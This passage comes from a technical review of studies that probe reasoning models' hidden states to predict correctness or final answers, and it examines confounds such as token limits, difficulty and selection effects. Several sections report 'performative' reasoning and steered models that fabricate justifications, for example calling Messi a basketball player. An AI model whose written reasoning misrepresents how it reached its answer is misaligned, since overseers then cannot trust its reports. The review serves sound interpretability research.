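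The opening can matter more when models sample their tokens at random, as they usually do in practice. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that in three R1-Distill models, traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average than those that began with "To" or "First". To test whether the word itself caused the difference, the researchers took the first 200 tokens of existing traces, changed only the first token, and let the models continue. When "To" replaced "Okay" or "Alright" in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on GSM8K, the remaining reasoning shrank from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The first token is therefore a much better predictor of a trace's length than of whether its answer will be right.

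### When "wrong" means "unfinished"

David stopped Qwen3-8B after 512 tokens, which makes length matter more to a correctness probe than it would if the model could always finish. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 reached that limit, and the accuracies for the two halves imply about 620 wrong answers. David does not explain how traces without a final answer were labelled. If most of them counted as wrong, most of the failures could be cases where the model ran out of tokens. The low accuracy on hard problems also suggests this, since R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of about the same size, solves 92.8% of MATH-500 when it has enough tokens.

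A probe could predict such failures without any information about the quality of the reasoning. If a trace longer than 512 tokens counts as a wrong answer, a good predictor of length is also a good predictor of correctness. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict the length of a trace from the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning. On MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.84 for an R1-Distill-Qwen model, and it exceeded 0.8 across a range of model sizes. The predictions improved in the deeper layers, and David's probe read the deepest one.

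Length and correctness are hard to separate even without a limit. Sheng and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states of harder and easier questions, then added or subtracted this vector while the model was running. Subtracting it shortened the traces and generally lowered accuracy. Adding a small amount raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 from 50.4% to 55.0%, though on only 30 problems. The hidden state at the end of the question therefore carries information that affects how long the model reasons, which Sheng and colleagues call planning. This information is closely tied to difficulty. A correctness probe trained on the same state could pick it up, and the probe's predictions would then look like foresight about the answer.

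The 512-token limit also applies to Afzal and colleagues' study. Llama's answers to the Olympiad problems, on which the probe did best, averaged 402 tokens, so many of them must have come close to the limit or reached it. The ordinary models in that study write much less than a distilled reasoning model, so the limit probably affected the results less than in David's experiment, but it may still have contributed to the 76.4%.

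Tests of early prediction also have to exclude traces in which the model has already stated an answer. David removed obvious cases but acknowledges that subtler clues may remain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies a different kind of model, dropped every trace that stated an answer within 48 tokens and still reports an AUROC of 0.76.

### Why later readings can look worse

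In David's experiment, the probe's AUROC stayed around 0.8 for about the first hundred tokens and then declined. This decline does not show that the model's encoding of correctness weakens, because the set of traces also changes. A probe at token 256 can only be tested on traces at least 256 tokens long, and the traces for most of the easy problems have ended by then.

The predictor that uses only whether a problem is easy or hard shows how strong this selection effect can be. Its AUROC is 0.77 on the full set of 1,500 problems. If only hard problems were left at a later reading, it would give every trace the same score, and its AUROC would drop to 0.5 even though nothing inside the model had changed.

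Late readings have two further problems. The traces that last that long mostly end in wrong answers, so the probe has few right ones to learn from. The sample also shrinks. With a fifth of the data held out for testing, David had about 300 test traces at token 4 but only about 113 at token 512, so small changes at the end of the curve mean very little.

To avoid this selection effect, David followed the same set of longer traces throughout and found that the early AUROC stayed above 0.84. Accuracy was also nearly constant from one reading to the next within both the easy and the hard problems. These checks support the selection explanation for the decline, but they don't remove the effect of the token limit, which is greatest on the longer traces.

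Some researchers measure progress as a percentage of the finished text instead of using fixed token counts. Every trace then contributes to every reading, so traces from easy problems no longer drop out. But where each reading falls now depends on the trace's final length. The 10% point comes at token 30 in a 300-token answer and at token 50 in a 500-token one. If the hidden state carries any information about its position in the text, a probe at the 10% point can roughly estimate the full length of the answer, which depends on tokens the model has not yet written. This method also can't be used on a live trace, because its final length is unknown until it ends.

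### On the way to an intermediate answer

Zhang and colleagues tested a distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, partway through its reasoning on MATH. They reused their labelled chunks, but took the hidden state at the end of every paragraph in a chunk and gave it the label of the next intermediate answer. They then trained a probe on these states to predict whether the upcoming answer would be right.

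Prediction accuracy rose steeply over the first 10% of the chunk, barely changed for most of the rest, and rose again in the final 10%. It was 65% at the 10% point, 69% at the halfway point, 74% at the 95% point, and 79% at its peak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early positions contain significant information about correctness.

| Point in the chunk | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
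| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| Peak | 79% |

These figures are less impressive given that about 77% of the answers in the training chunks are right. The precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for their end-of-chunk probe imply a lower share in the test set, closer to 70%. Even against that lower share, the probe does worse at the 10% point than always predicting "right". It does about as well halfway through, and better only near the end.

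This does not prove that the signal is absent at the 10% point, because accuracy alone cannot establish how much the model's states reveal there. The share of right labels may differ in this test, because a chunk with twenty paragraphs supplies many more hidden states than a chunk with three. If wrong attempts tend to be longer, weighting by paragraph would lower the share of right labels and make 65% or 69% a better result. The weighted loss can also lower accuracy on a set where most answers are right. AUROC, which Zhang and colleagues plot alongside accuracy, would be a fairer measure, and it also rises closer to the answer.

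A second difficulty is that most predictions made "before the answer" come after an earlier answer to the same problem. With nearly seven chunks per problem, this is true of about 85% of chunks, and many of those only recheck the earlier answer. At the start of such a chunk, a probe could estimate whether the previous answer was right and use that estimate to predict whether the next one will be. This would also explain why accuracy climbs so fast in the opening paragraphs, where the model often states what it is about to recheck.

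Some readings may even come after the answer they are supposed to predict. Stretches of text that contained no answer were merged with the nearest chunk that did. If the merged text came after the answer, as a passage of reflection might, the answer lies in the middle of the chunk, and the reading at the 95% point comes after it. A cleaner test would use only the first chunk of each trace and stop at the last paragraph before the answer appears.

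The experiment does show that the probe's probabilities improved during the reasoning. Calibration error was highest at the first paragraph and fell to its minimum of 0.03 at about the 60% point, while the Brier score kept improving until the end. Because the Brier score also reflects ranking, the probe must have kept getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones after its calibration stopped improving.

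### What flat and rising curves imply

Afzal and colleagues took readings at every 10% of the output, so their curves are the most complete, but the models they studied were not distilled.

| Model and dataset | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
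| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

*Probe accuracy (%) at different points in the output.*

Llama's curve for the Olympiad problems is flat, meaning the probe does as well before the first token as after the last. One explanation is that the question largely settles whether the model will succeed, because the model can solve some problems and not others, so the working adds little information. Another is that the later states do contain more information, such as about particular mistakes, but in a form this probe cannot extract. A probe that detects difficulty would be expected to produce a flat curve, since a problem's difficulty doesn't change while the model works on it.

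The curves for AQuA rise, and Mistral's rises mostly over the last tenth of the output, from 67.4% to 80.2%. The text explains at least part of this jump. When Mistral was wrong, it often ended by stating that none of the multiple-choice options matched its result. The BERT classifier, which saw only the text, also improved over the same stretch, from 68.1% to 71.8%. A rising curve means that the reasoning gives the probe information it could not get from the question, but that information may just be a statement in the output that something went wrong.

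Both AQuA curves dip sharply at the 10% point, probably because the hidden state at a single token, perhaps in the middle of a routine restatement of the problem, doesn't contain everything the model could use. The model can still attend to the question, so the information cannot be entirely lost. A low score at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model as a whole lacks the information.

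*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) has the best available comparison of early and late readings from a distilled model. On MATH-500 problems, its linear probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an AUROC of 0.69 after the first reasoning step and 0.85 at the end of the trace. The model got 76% of the answers right, so even 200 test problems would include only about 48 failures, which makes the first figure uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The gap between the two figures is still probably too large to be chance. The 76% accuracy is well below the 92.8% that DeepSeek reports for the model on this benchmark, so unfinished traces may also have affected these results.

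Yuan and colleagues contrast this rise with Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model, whose AUROC was 0.79 after the first step and 0.80 for the full trace. They infer that this model's first step contains nearly everything the probe can learn. But those two numbers come from only 89 problems, and in the same study the model's full-trace AUROC was 0.95 on 200 problems. If 0.95 is used as the full-trace figure, the ordinary model's AUROC also rises after the first step. The study is reasonable evidence that the signal grows in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but poor evidence that distilled and ordinary models differ in this respect.

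The first step can still matter a good deal. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compares the answer Qwen3-8B gives after only its first reasoning step with its final answer. If the early answer is wrong, the final one is more likely to be wrong, at every difficulty level tested. A probe that reads the end of the first step may therefore be detecting a bad start that a careful reader could also notice. The model still has thousands of tokens left to recover from that start.

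The more a model reasons, the less its correctness should be predictable from the question alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues found results consistent with this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high. As effort increased, accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The text classifier also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58, so the wording of the questions had become less predictive of which ones the model would fail. Some of the signal may still be present in a form that a linear probe misses, because a small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort. Nobody has run the same comparison on an R1-Distill model, whose traces are long by default.

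How to interpret a rise also depends on how the model chose its tokens. If it sampled them at random, part of the outcome depends on choices made during the trace, which no probe could have predicted beforehand. Yuan and colleagues, David, and Afzal and colleagues all used greedy decoding for their main results. With greedy decoding, the question and the model together fix the outcome before the first token, so the rise from 0.69 to 0.85 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B cannot come from random token choices. The model had to carry out the reasoning before its eventual success or failure appeared in a form that a linear probe could read.

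## Knowing which answer is coming versus whether it is right

A probe can predict which answer a model will give without predicting whether that answer is right. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, the correct one is t, and the model will choose a. An answer probe estimates the probability that a is each of the four options. A correctness probe, the kind discussed so far, estimates the probability that a = t. If an answer probe gives B a probability of 0.99, the model will almost certainly answer B, but B may be wrong.

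In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away in order to wash a car. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive. Over 210 runs, with and without a reasoning trace, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Someone who always guessed "walk" would correctly predict 95% of the model's recommendations, even though all the "walk" recommendations were wrong.

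Jo also tried to read the recommendation from the hidden states with a second language model trained to answer questions about activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the reading was "walk" in 10 of the 16 examined runs that ended in "walk", compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. But it was also "walk" in five of the six that ended in "drive". The model may have switched late in those runs, or the readings may have been wrong, and the sample is too small to tell which.

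A hidden state could contain both the model's answer, a, and the true answer, t. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained one probe to recover a model's own result and another to recover the true result, and reported accuracies above 90% for both. The second probe may have done some of the arithmetic itself, since the numbers in the question are also readable. Even if both results are present, a linear probe can't compare them. With two options coded as +1 and −1, the answer is right when a × t = 1, and no weighted sum of a and t separates those cases from the rest. A linear correctness probe therefore needs the hidden state to already contain the result of such a comparison, or something that merely accompanies success, such as the question being easy.

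### Probes that pool over many tokens

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained answer probes on DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the four R1-Distill-Qwen models. They trained the probes on questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and tested them on another 528 questions. The label was the option the model finally chose, whether or not it was correct, so a probe could be perfectly accurate even if the model got every question wrong.

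Their main tool is an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. In its basic form:

α_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j)

p = softmax(V · Σ_i α_i h_i)

The learned vector q scores each token's hidden state h_i, and the first formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The matrix V converts the weighted average into four scores, one per option, and softmax turns these into probabilities. During training, Boppana and colleagues cut the traces at random points so that the probe would work on unfinished reasoning.

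For DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe reading one token at a time reached 31.9%, barely above chance (about 28%). This is probably because the model doesn't repeat its current answer in every hidden state. A token midway through a restatement of option C may carry little beyond what the model needs to continue the sentence. An attention probe can give such tokens almost no weight and draw on an earlier token where the answer was easier to read.

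This result does not show that single-token linear probes are useless in general. The correctness probes in earlier sections read chosen positions, such as the end of the question or of an intermediate answer, whereas this one had to work anywhere in a trace. It also had to predict a letter, and "B" stands for something different in every question.

As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.2%, which they take as evidence that the real probe reads out information instead of solving the questions itself. The control can't settle this, because no probe, however powerful, could learn random labels in a way that carried over to new questions. The probe's simple form is a better argument, since a single weighted average can do little to work out an answer.

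### Probe, forced answer and text reader

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace. In forced answering, they cut the trace short, made the model answer immediately, and read the probabilities it gave to the four letters. They also gave the question and the partial trace to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had it infer which option the model was leaning towards.

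| Model | Probe accuracy, averaged over the trace | Comparison on MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% | Probe starts near chance and rises mainly in the second half, but stays ahead of both other methods |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.5% | Probe ahead of both other methods |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.8% | Probe and forced answering similar in the first half, then forced answering gets worse |
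| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.4% | Much the same as for the 14B model |

The answer seems to be readable earlier in larger models, perhaps because they can recall more answers without working them out. This trend is less certain than it looks from the averages, because the table uses the best layer for each model, and in the 14B model the probes at most other layers failed, possibly because training was unstable. The curves for the 7B, 14B and 32B models are also similar.

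Forced answering is an imperfect measure of what a distilled model would answer, because the R1-Distill models were trained on finished traces, not on ones that stop abruptly. This could explain why the probe does better on the two smallest models. It could also explain why, oddly, forced answers at 14B and 32B match the final answer less often as the reasoning proceeds.

The text reader is also at a disadvantage, because it is told not to solve the question and to return "N/A" unless the trace clearly favours an option, while the probe always picks one. Early in a trace, the gap between them therefore shows that the model has not yet written down a preference, which is what Boppana and colleagues wanted to measure. It does not show that the hidden states contain something an outsider couldn't work out. A strong model allowed to answer the questions itself would often predict DeepSeek-R1's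 choices, because both would usually be right.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing out deliberation after it has internally settled on an answer. They measured this as the difference in how the accuracies of the probe and the text reader changed over the trace, with 0 meaning that the two rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

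Forced answering gave the same contrast as the probes, which were trained only on MMLU-Redux and could have been worse on GPQA for that reason. Forced answering needs no training, so it doesn't have this problem. These two models often settle on an answer almost immediately on easy questions that mostly require recall, but they usually need the reasoning to reach an answer on hard ones.

Neither of these models is distilled. Boppana and colleagues left GPQA out of their tests of the R1-Distill models because it was too hard for the smaller ones, whose answers collapsed onto particular letters. Other evidence suggests that distilled models settle on an answer later. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared the answers that models gave before and after reasoning on five multiple-choice datasets, mostly of commonsense and analytical questions.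 Three R1-Distill models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The distilled models' confidence in their final answer often jumped only near the end of the trace.

Forcing an answer before any reasoning may again explain some of the 65%, though QwQ-32B also writes long traces by default and changed its answers much less. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a model before and after distillation on medical questions and found a smaller shift in the same direction. The probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning was 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one.

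Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared R1-Distill-Qwen models with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size and found no consistent difference in how closely internal commitment matched the written trace. But they measured commitment by the probability of the correct answer, so a model firmly settled on a wrong option would count as uncommitted. Their results therefore don't separate whether a model has settled on an answer from whether that answer is right.

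### Reading and steering the answer before the reasoning

In instruction-tuned models, the answer can often be predicted from the activations before the reasoning starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five such models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they found a direction w by taking the difference between two average activations, here at the last token before the reasoning. They compared questions the model went on to answer "yes" with those it answered "no", rather than questions it got right with those it got wrong. The AUROC here therefore measures how well the scores separate "yes" from "no" answers, whether or not those answers are right.

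| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The AUROC exceeds 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Logical deduction is the exception, and it is also the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most overall, which suggests the models often worked out those answers as they wrote.

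To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. They used questions that the model had originally answered correctly and pushed towards the opposite answer. This often flipped the answer, more often than random pushes of the same size did. The traces sometimes changed to fit the new answer. In one, the model justified its new answer by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player.

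The experiment also shows why an answer direction is not a correctness direction. Pushing the model towards "yes" makes it wrong whenever the correct answer is "no", but could make it right on a question it had wrongly answered "no".

It is less clear that steering altered a decision made before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have acted directly on the answer tokens. Strong steering also damaged the reasoning. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, a judge model labeled 108 traces as both containing false premises and reaching a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

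The one reasoning model in the study, GPT-OSS-20B, behaved differently. Its AUROC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on its answers. The study included no distilled models, so its results for instruction-tuned models are weak evidence of whether R1-Distill students commit to answers in the same way.

### Whether early commitment predicts correctness

Early commitment could still produce a correctness signal indirectly. If a model settles quickly on easy questions and usually gets them right, a probe that detects only whether the answer has settled will also predict success. Suppose the model settles early on half the questions and gets 95% of them right, then settles late on the other half and gets 65% of those right. A probe that outputs only "early" or "late" would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.73, without any information about which option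 is correct.

There is some evidence for this within a single task. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2025 correctness probes, tracked the probabilities that Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave to "yes" and "no" as it compared two sums. They counted an answer as settled once its probability reached about 88% and the model's preference no longer switched. Eight of the ten wrong answers settled before the model wrote them, on average 19 tokens ahead, compared with 31 tokens for all settled answers. Wrong answers thus tended to settle later, but this comparison includes only eight of them.

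*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tracked how uncertain the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was about its answer as it reasoned. The number of times this uncertainty failed to fall predicted correctness on both GSM8K and MATH-500. But the study stopped traces at 600 tokens, cutting off many before they reached an answer, so the result may again partly reflect which traces were unfinished.

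Successful early stopping is again weak evidence of a correctness signal. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the answer probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so further reasoning would have added little accuracy overall. But stopping early does not lower accuracy on questions the model would have gotten wrong anyway.

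Comparisons between tasks show that the shortcut can fail badly. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) cut traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after each sentence, forced the model to answer, and found the point where its answer stopped changing.

| Questions | Typical point where the answer settles (share of the trace) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (trivia) | near 0 | 35.0% |
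| GSM8K | about 0.8 | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | about 0.8 | 91.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | about 0.9 | 33.3% |
| AIME 2024 | about 0.9 | 73.3% |

The model settles on an answer almost at once for trivia and is usually wrong, but on MATH-500 it settles late and is usually right. When it settles early, further reasoning won't change the answer. This can happen because the model has recalled the right fact, or because it lacks the fact and reasoning cannot supply it. If an equal mix of trivia and MATH-500 questions were tested, and every trivia answer settled early and every MATH-500 answer settled late, using early settling to predict correctness would give an AUROC of about 0.20, far worse than guessing.

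Early commitment can therefore help a probe predict correctness on one kind of question and mislead it on another. None of these studies measured how much of a correctness probe's score comes from early commitment. A study could test this by giving a second predictor only the answer probe's highest probability, then measuring how much adding the correctness probe improves its predictions. It could also train a correctness probe on mathematics and test it on an even mix of mathematics and trivia, where a probe that relied mainly on early commitment should do worse than chance.

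## Question difficulty and visible text as rival explanations

Suppose a model attempts a set of questions, half of them easy and half hard, and gets 90% of the easy ones right but only 10% of the hard ones. A probe that detects nothing but difficulty gives every attempt at an easy question a high score and every attempt at a hard question a low one. Half of all answers are right. Of the right answers, 90% are to easy questions, and of the wrong answers, 90% are to hard questions. Drawing one right and one wrong answer at random gives four possible kinds of pair:

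| Right answer is to | Wrong answer is to | Share of pairs | Credit towards AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| an easy question | a hard question | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| an easy question | an easy question | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 (tie) |
| a hard question | a hard question | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 (tie) |
| a hard question | an easy question | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90. If both answers in each pair are to the same question, every pair is a tie, so the within-question AUROC is 0.50. This probe has no information about how any particular attempt is going, yet it scores as well as most of the correctness probes described so far.

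Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the relation between the two numbers:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. If the model attempts each question once, λ is zero, and a probe that detects only difficulty could produce a pooled AUROC of any size. More attempts per question barely raise λ. With ten attempts at each of the 100 questions in the example, there are 500 right and 500 wrong answers, which make 250,000 pairs. Each question contributes only nine same-question pairs, so λ is 900 / 250,000, or 0.0036. The within-question AUROC therefore hardly affects the pooled one, and researchers have to compute it separately.

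Difficulty is also a strong predictor in real data. Bulut took 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces on 91,573 mathematics problems and predicted each outcome from the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though the predictor used neither the question nor the trace and 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This shows that difficulty alone could produce the scores researchers usually report, though it doesn't prove that probes rely on difficulty.

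Other properties of a question can work in the same way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that mix easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. The model gets nearly all the earlier ones right and the later ones wrong, so a "correctness" probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The study adds questions about obscure older facts that the model still gets wrong, and compares each probe with a classifier that sees only features of the prompt, such as its year, domain, length and keywords. It notes that most probing studies leave out this comparison. In mathematics, the obvious shortcut is difficulty. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained correctness probes on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the probes' scores correlated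 with the difficulty levels of MATH problems.

### The first 512 tokens of an R1-Distill model

Bulut also ran a within-question test on a distilled model, using a public set of 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts at each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. To recover the hidden states, Bulut fed the stored text through a compressed version of the model, which only approximates the original. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, almost exactly what David reported for Qwen3-8B. Bulut then tested the same probe within questions, on the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, which account for 94% of all failures. The within-question AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

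The result at token 4 is unsurprising, because two attempts at the same problem can differ by at most four tokens at that point. The later readings are more informative because the attempts have had time to diverge, but they still cover only the start of the trace. This model's MATH traces average roughly 4,000 tokens, based on the chunk counts and lengths that Zhang and colleagues report.

The pooled AUROC also fell quickly, to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32, although the set of traces stayed the same up to token 128. Bulut concludes that the probe relied on leftover information about the question, which fades from the latest hidden states as the model writes. David's probe, by contrast, stayed near 0.8 for about a hundred tokens. The two studies used different models and problems, and David's 512-token limit may have made length part of what the probe was predicting, so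 it is hard to say which of these explains the difference.

A probe trained on many questions at once might miss differences between attempts at the same question because difficulty is easier to learn. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes whatever all attempts at a problem have in common. The new probe was at chance at token 4, reached 0.556 at token 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 afterwards. The hidden states therefore contain some information about individual attempts, but on average very little. Probes fitted to one problem at a time found a strong signal in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had skipped most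 of its reasoning.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this is good evidence that very early "predictions of correctness" are mostly estimates of difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about readings taken at intermediate answers, thousands of tokens later, where Zhang and colleagues found their signal. Bulut predicts that the same controls would substantially shrink those scores too, but has not tested this.

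### A looped model before it states an answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) has the most thorough set of controls, but it studies Ouro-RLTT, which is not a distilled reasoning model. Ouro-RLTT has 2.6 billion parameters and passes every token through the same 48 layers four times, and its training ended with reinforcement learning. The results are therefore more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about R1-Distill models.

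The main task was a synthetic logic puzzle. Each question lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model answered each question four times. In an earlier version of the study, the probe read everything up to the line that announces the final answer, but an audit found that 56% of the usable responses in one set had already stated the correct answer by that line. For the new test, Kirin wrote a detector for stated answers and cut every response at 48 tokens, the longest cutoff at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. Kirin finalized the detector and the rule for choosing the cutoff before generating any data, and dropped the responses that the detector flagged.

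On 599 new questions, the probe on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758. A token-confidence baseline, which used the average and lowest log-probability of the tokens written so far, reached 0.515. The test included only 45 wrong answers, but even the lower end of the interval for the difference in AUROC is 0.129 in the probe's favor.

Difficulty accounts for much of this lead. Using only the number of reasoning steps a puzzle requires and the length of its prompt gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin made this check after seeing the main result, so a second test, on 1,164 harder questions, used an analysis fixed in advance.

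| Predictor | 599 questions | 1,164 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Question features | 0.686 | 0.681 (with token confidence) |
| Hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuned text reader | 0.770 | 0.701 |

*AUROC for predicting correctness from the first 48 tokens.*

On the harder questions, the hidden states did no better than a baseline that combined token confidence with six simple facts about the question. Combining all of these predictors gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval included zero depended on how the software happened to divide the questions for cross-validation, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 alternative divisions.

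One of the six features was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states already carry this information. A separate probe, trained to predict which option the model would choose, was tested on 155 wrong answers. It picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. Most of the model's answers in the training data were right, so the probe had probably learnt to find the correct option. The hidden states can evidently contain the correct answer even when the model goes on to give a wrong one.

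Kirin also found a technical error that could affect other studies. Earlier versions compressed the hidden states and the baseline features together before training the combined probe. Because the hidden states supplied 24,576 numbers and there were only a handful of baseline features, the baseline features kept about 0.01% of the weight and had almost no effect on the combined probe. A comparison that uses such a probe cannot show how much the hidden states add to the baseline features.

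#### Two answers to the same question

Question difficulty cannot explain the within-question results. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The pairs come from only 43 questions, so the interval is wide, from 64% to 83%. In a larger check of 237 pairs, using probes not trained on the question, the figure was 71%.

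The probe seems to detect whether the model will answer quickly. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model stated its wrong answer earlier in the text than its right one. The probe ranked those pairs correctly 76% of the time, but only 52% of the time in the remaining 52 pairs, which is about chance. Nearly all the answers came after the 48 tokens given to the probe, so it must have picked up earlier signs of a quick answer. These signs do help predict whether an individual attempt will be right, but detecting them is very different from recognising a flaw in the reasoning.

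The same signs are visible in the text. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. Across questions, DeBERTa did about as well as the probe. On the 73 pairs, its within-question AUROC was 0.719, compared with 0.740 for the probe. A classifier based only on the frequencies of words and short strings of characters ranked 75% of those pairs correctly.

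The comparison between hidden states and text depends heavily on the choice of text reader. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of only 0.552 on the 599 questions, and with this reader alone the hidden states would have looked far more informative than the text. DeBERTa's result was also fragile. When Kirin labelled each answer by the first option the model gave instead of the last, only 77 of 1,745 labels changed, but DeBERTa's AUROC on those questions fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.777. That comparison has only 29 wrong answers in the test set. A probe may beat a text reader only because the reader is poor, and a tie between them is weak evidence with so few wrong answers.

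The within-question result has not yet replicated elsewhere. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on a closely related Ouro model. The uncertainty intervals for both results include chance.

### Right answers labelled wrong

Token limits can create a spurious correctness signal, as noted earlier for David's study. Kirin measured how large the labelling error can be. The original GSM8K test stopped the model after 224 tokens and counted 60.6% of its answers as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be read were correct. Of 2,400 answers, the original test had labelled 747 correct ones as wrong, about four-fifths of all the answers it labelled wrong.

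The old GSM8K test had another flaw. It cut each solution just before the correct number appeared, to keep that number out of the text the probe read. Solutions that never reached the correct number continued to the final-answer line, so where the text stopped partly revealed the label.

The effect of a token limit depends on the model. Bulut tested two small reasoning models at several token limits on problems of intermediate difficulty, excluding those the models solved almost at once. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral-3 3B could reliably solve rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 E4B's share stayed between 10% and 12%. If both models were labelled at the same short limit, a "wrong" label would therefore usually mean that Ministral had not finished, but that Gemma could not solve the problem.

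This problem especially affects distilled models because their traces are long. Discarding the longest traces, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids false labels but also removes many of the hardest failures. It would be better to set a high length limit, report how many traces reach it, and run the analysis twice, once with the unfinished traces counted as wrong and once without them.

### A text baseline for Qwen3

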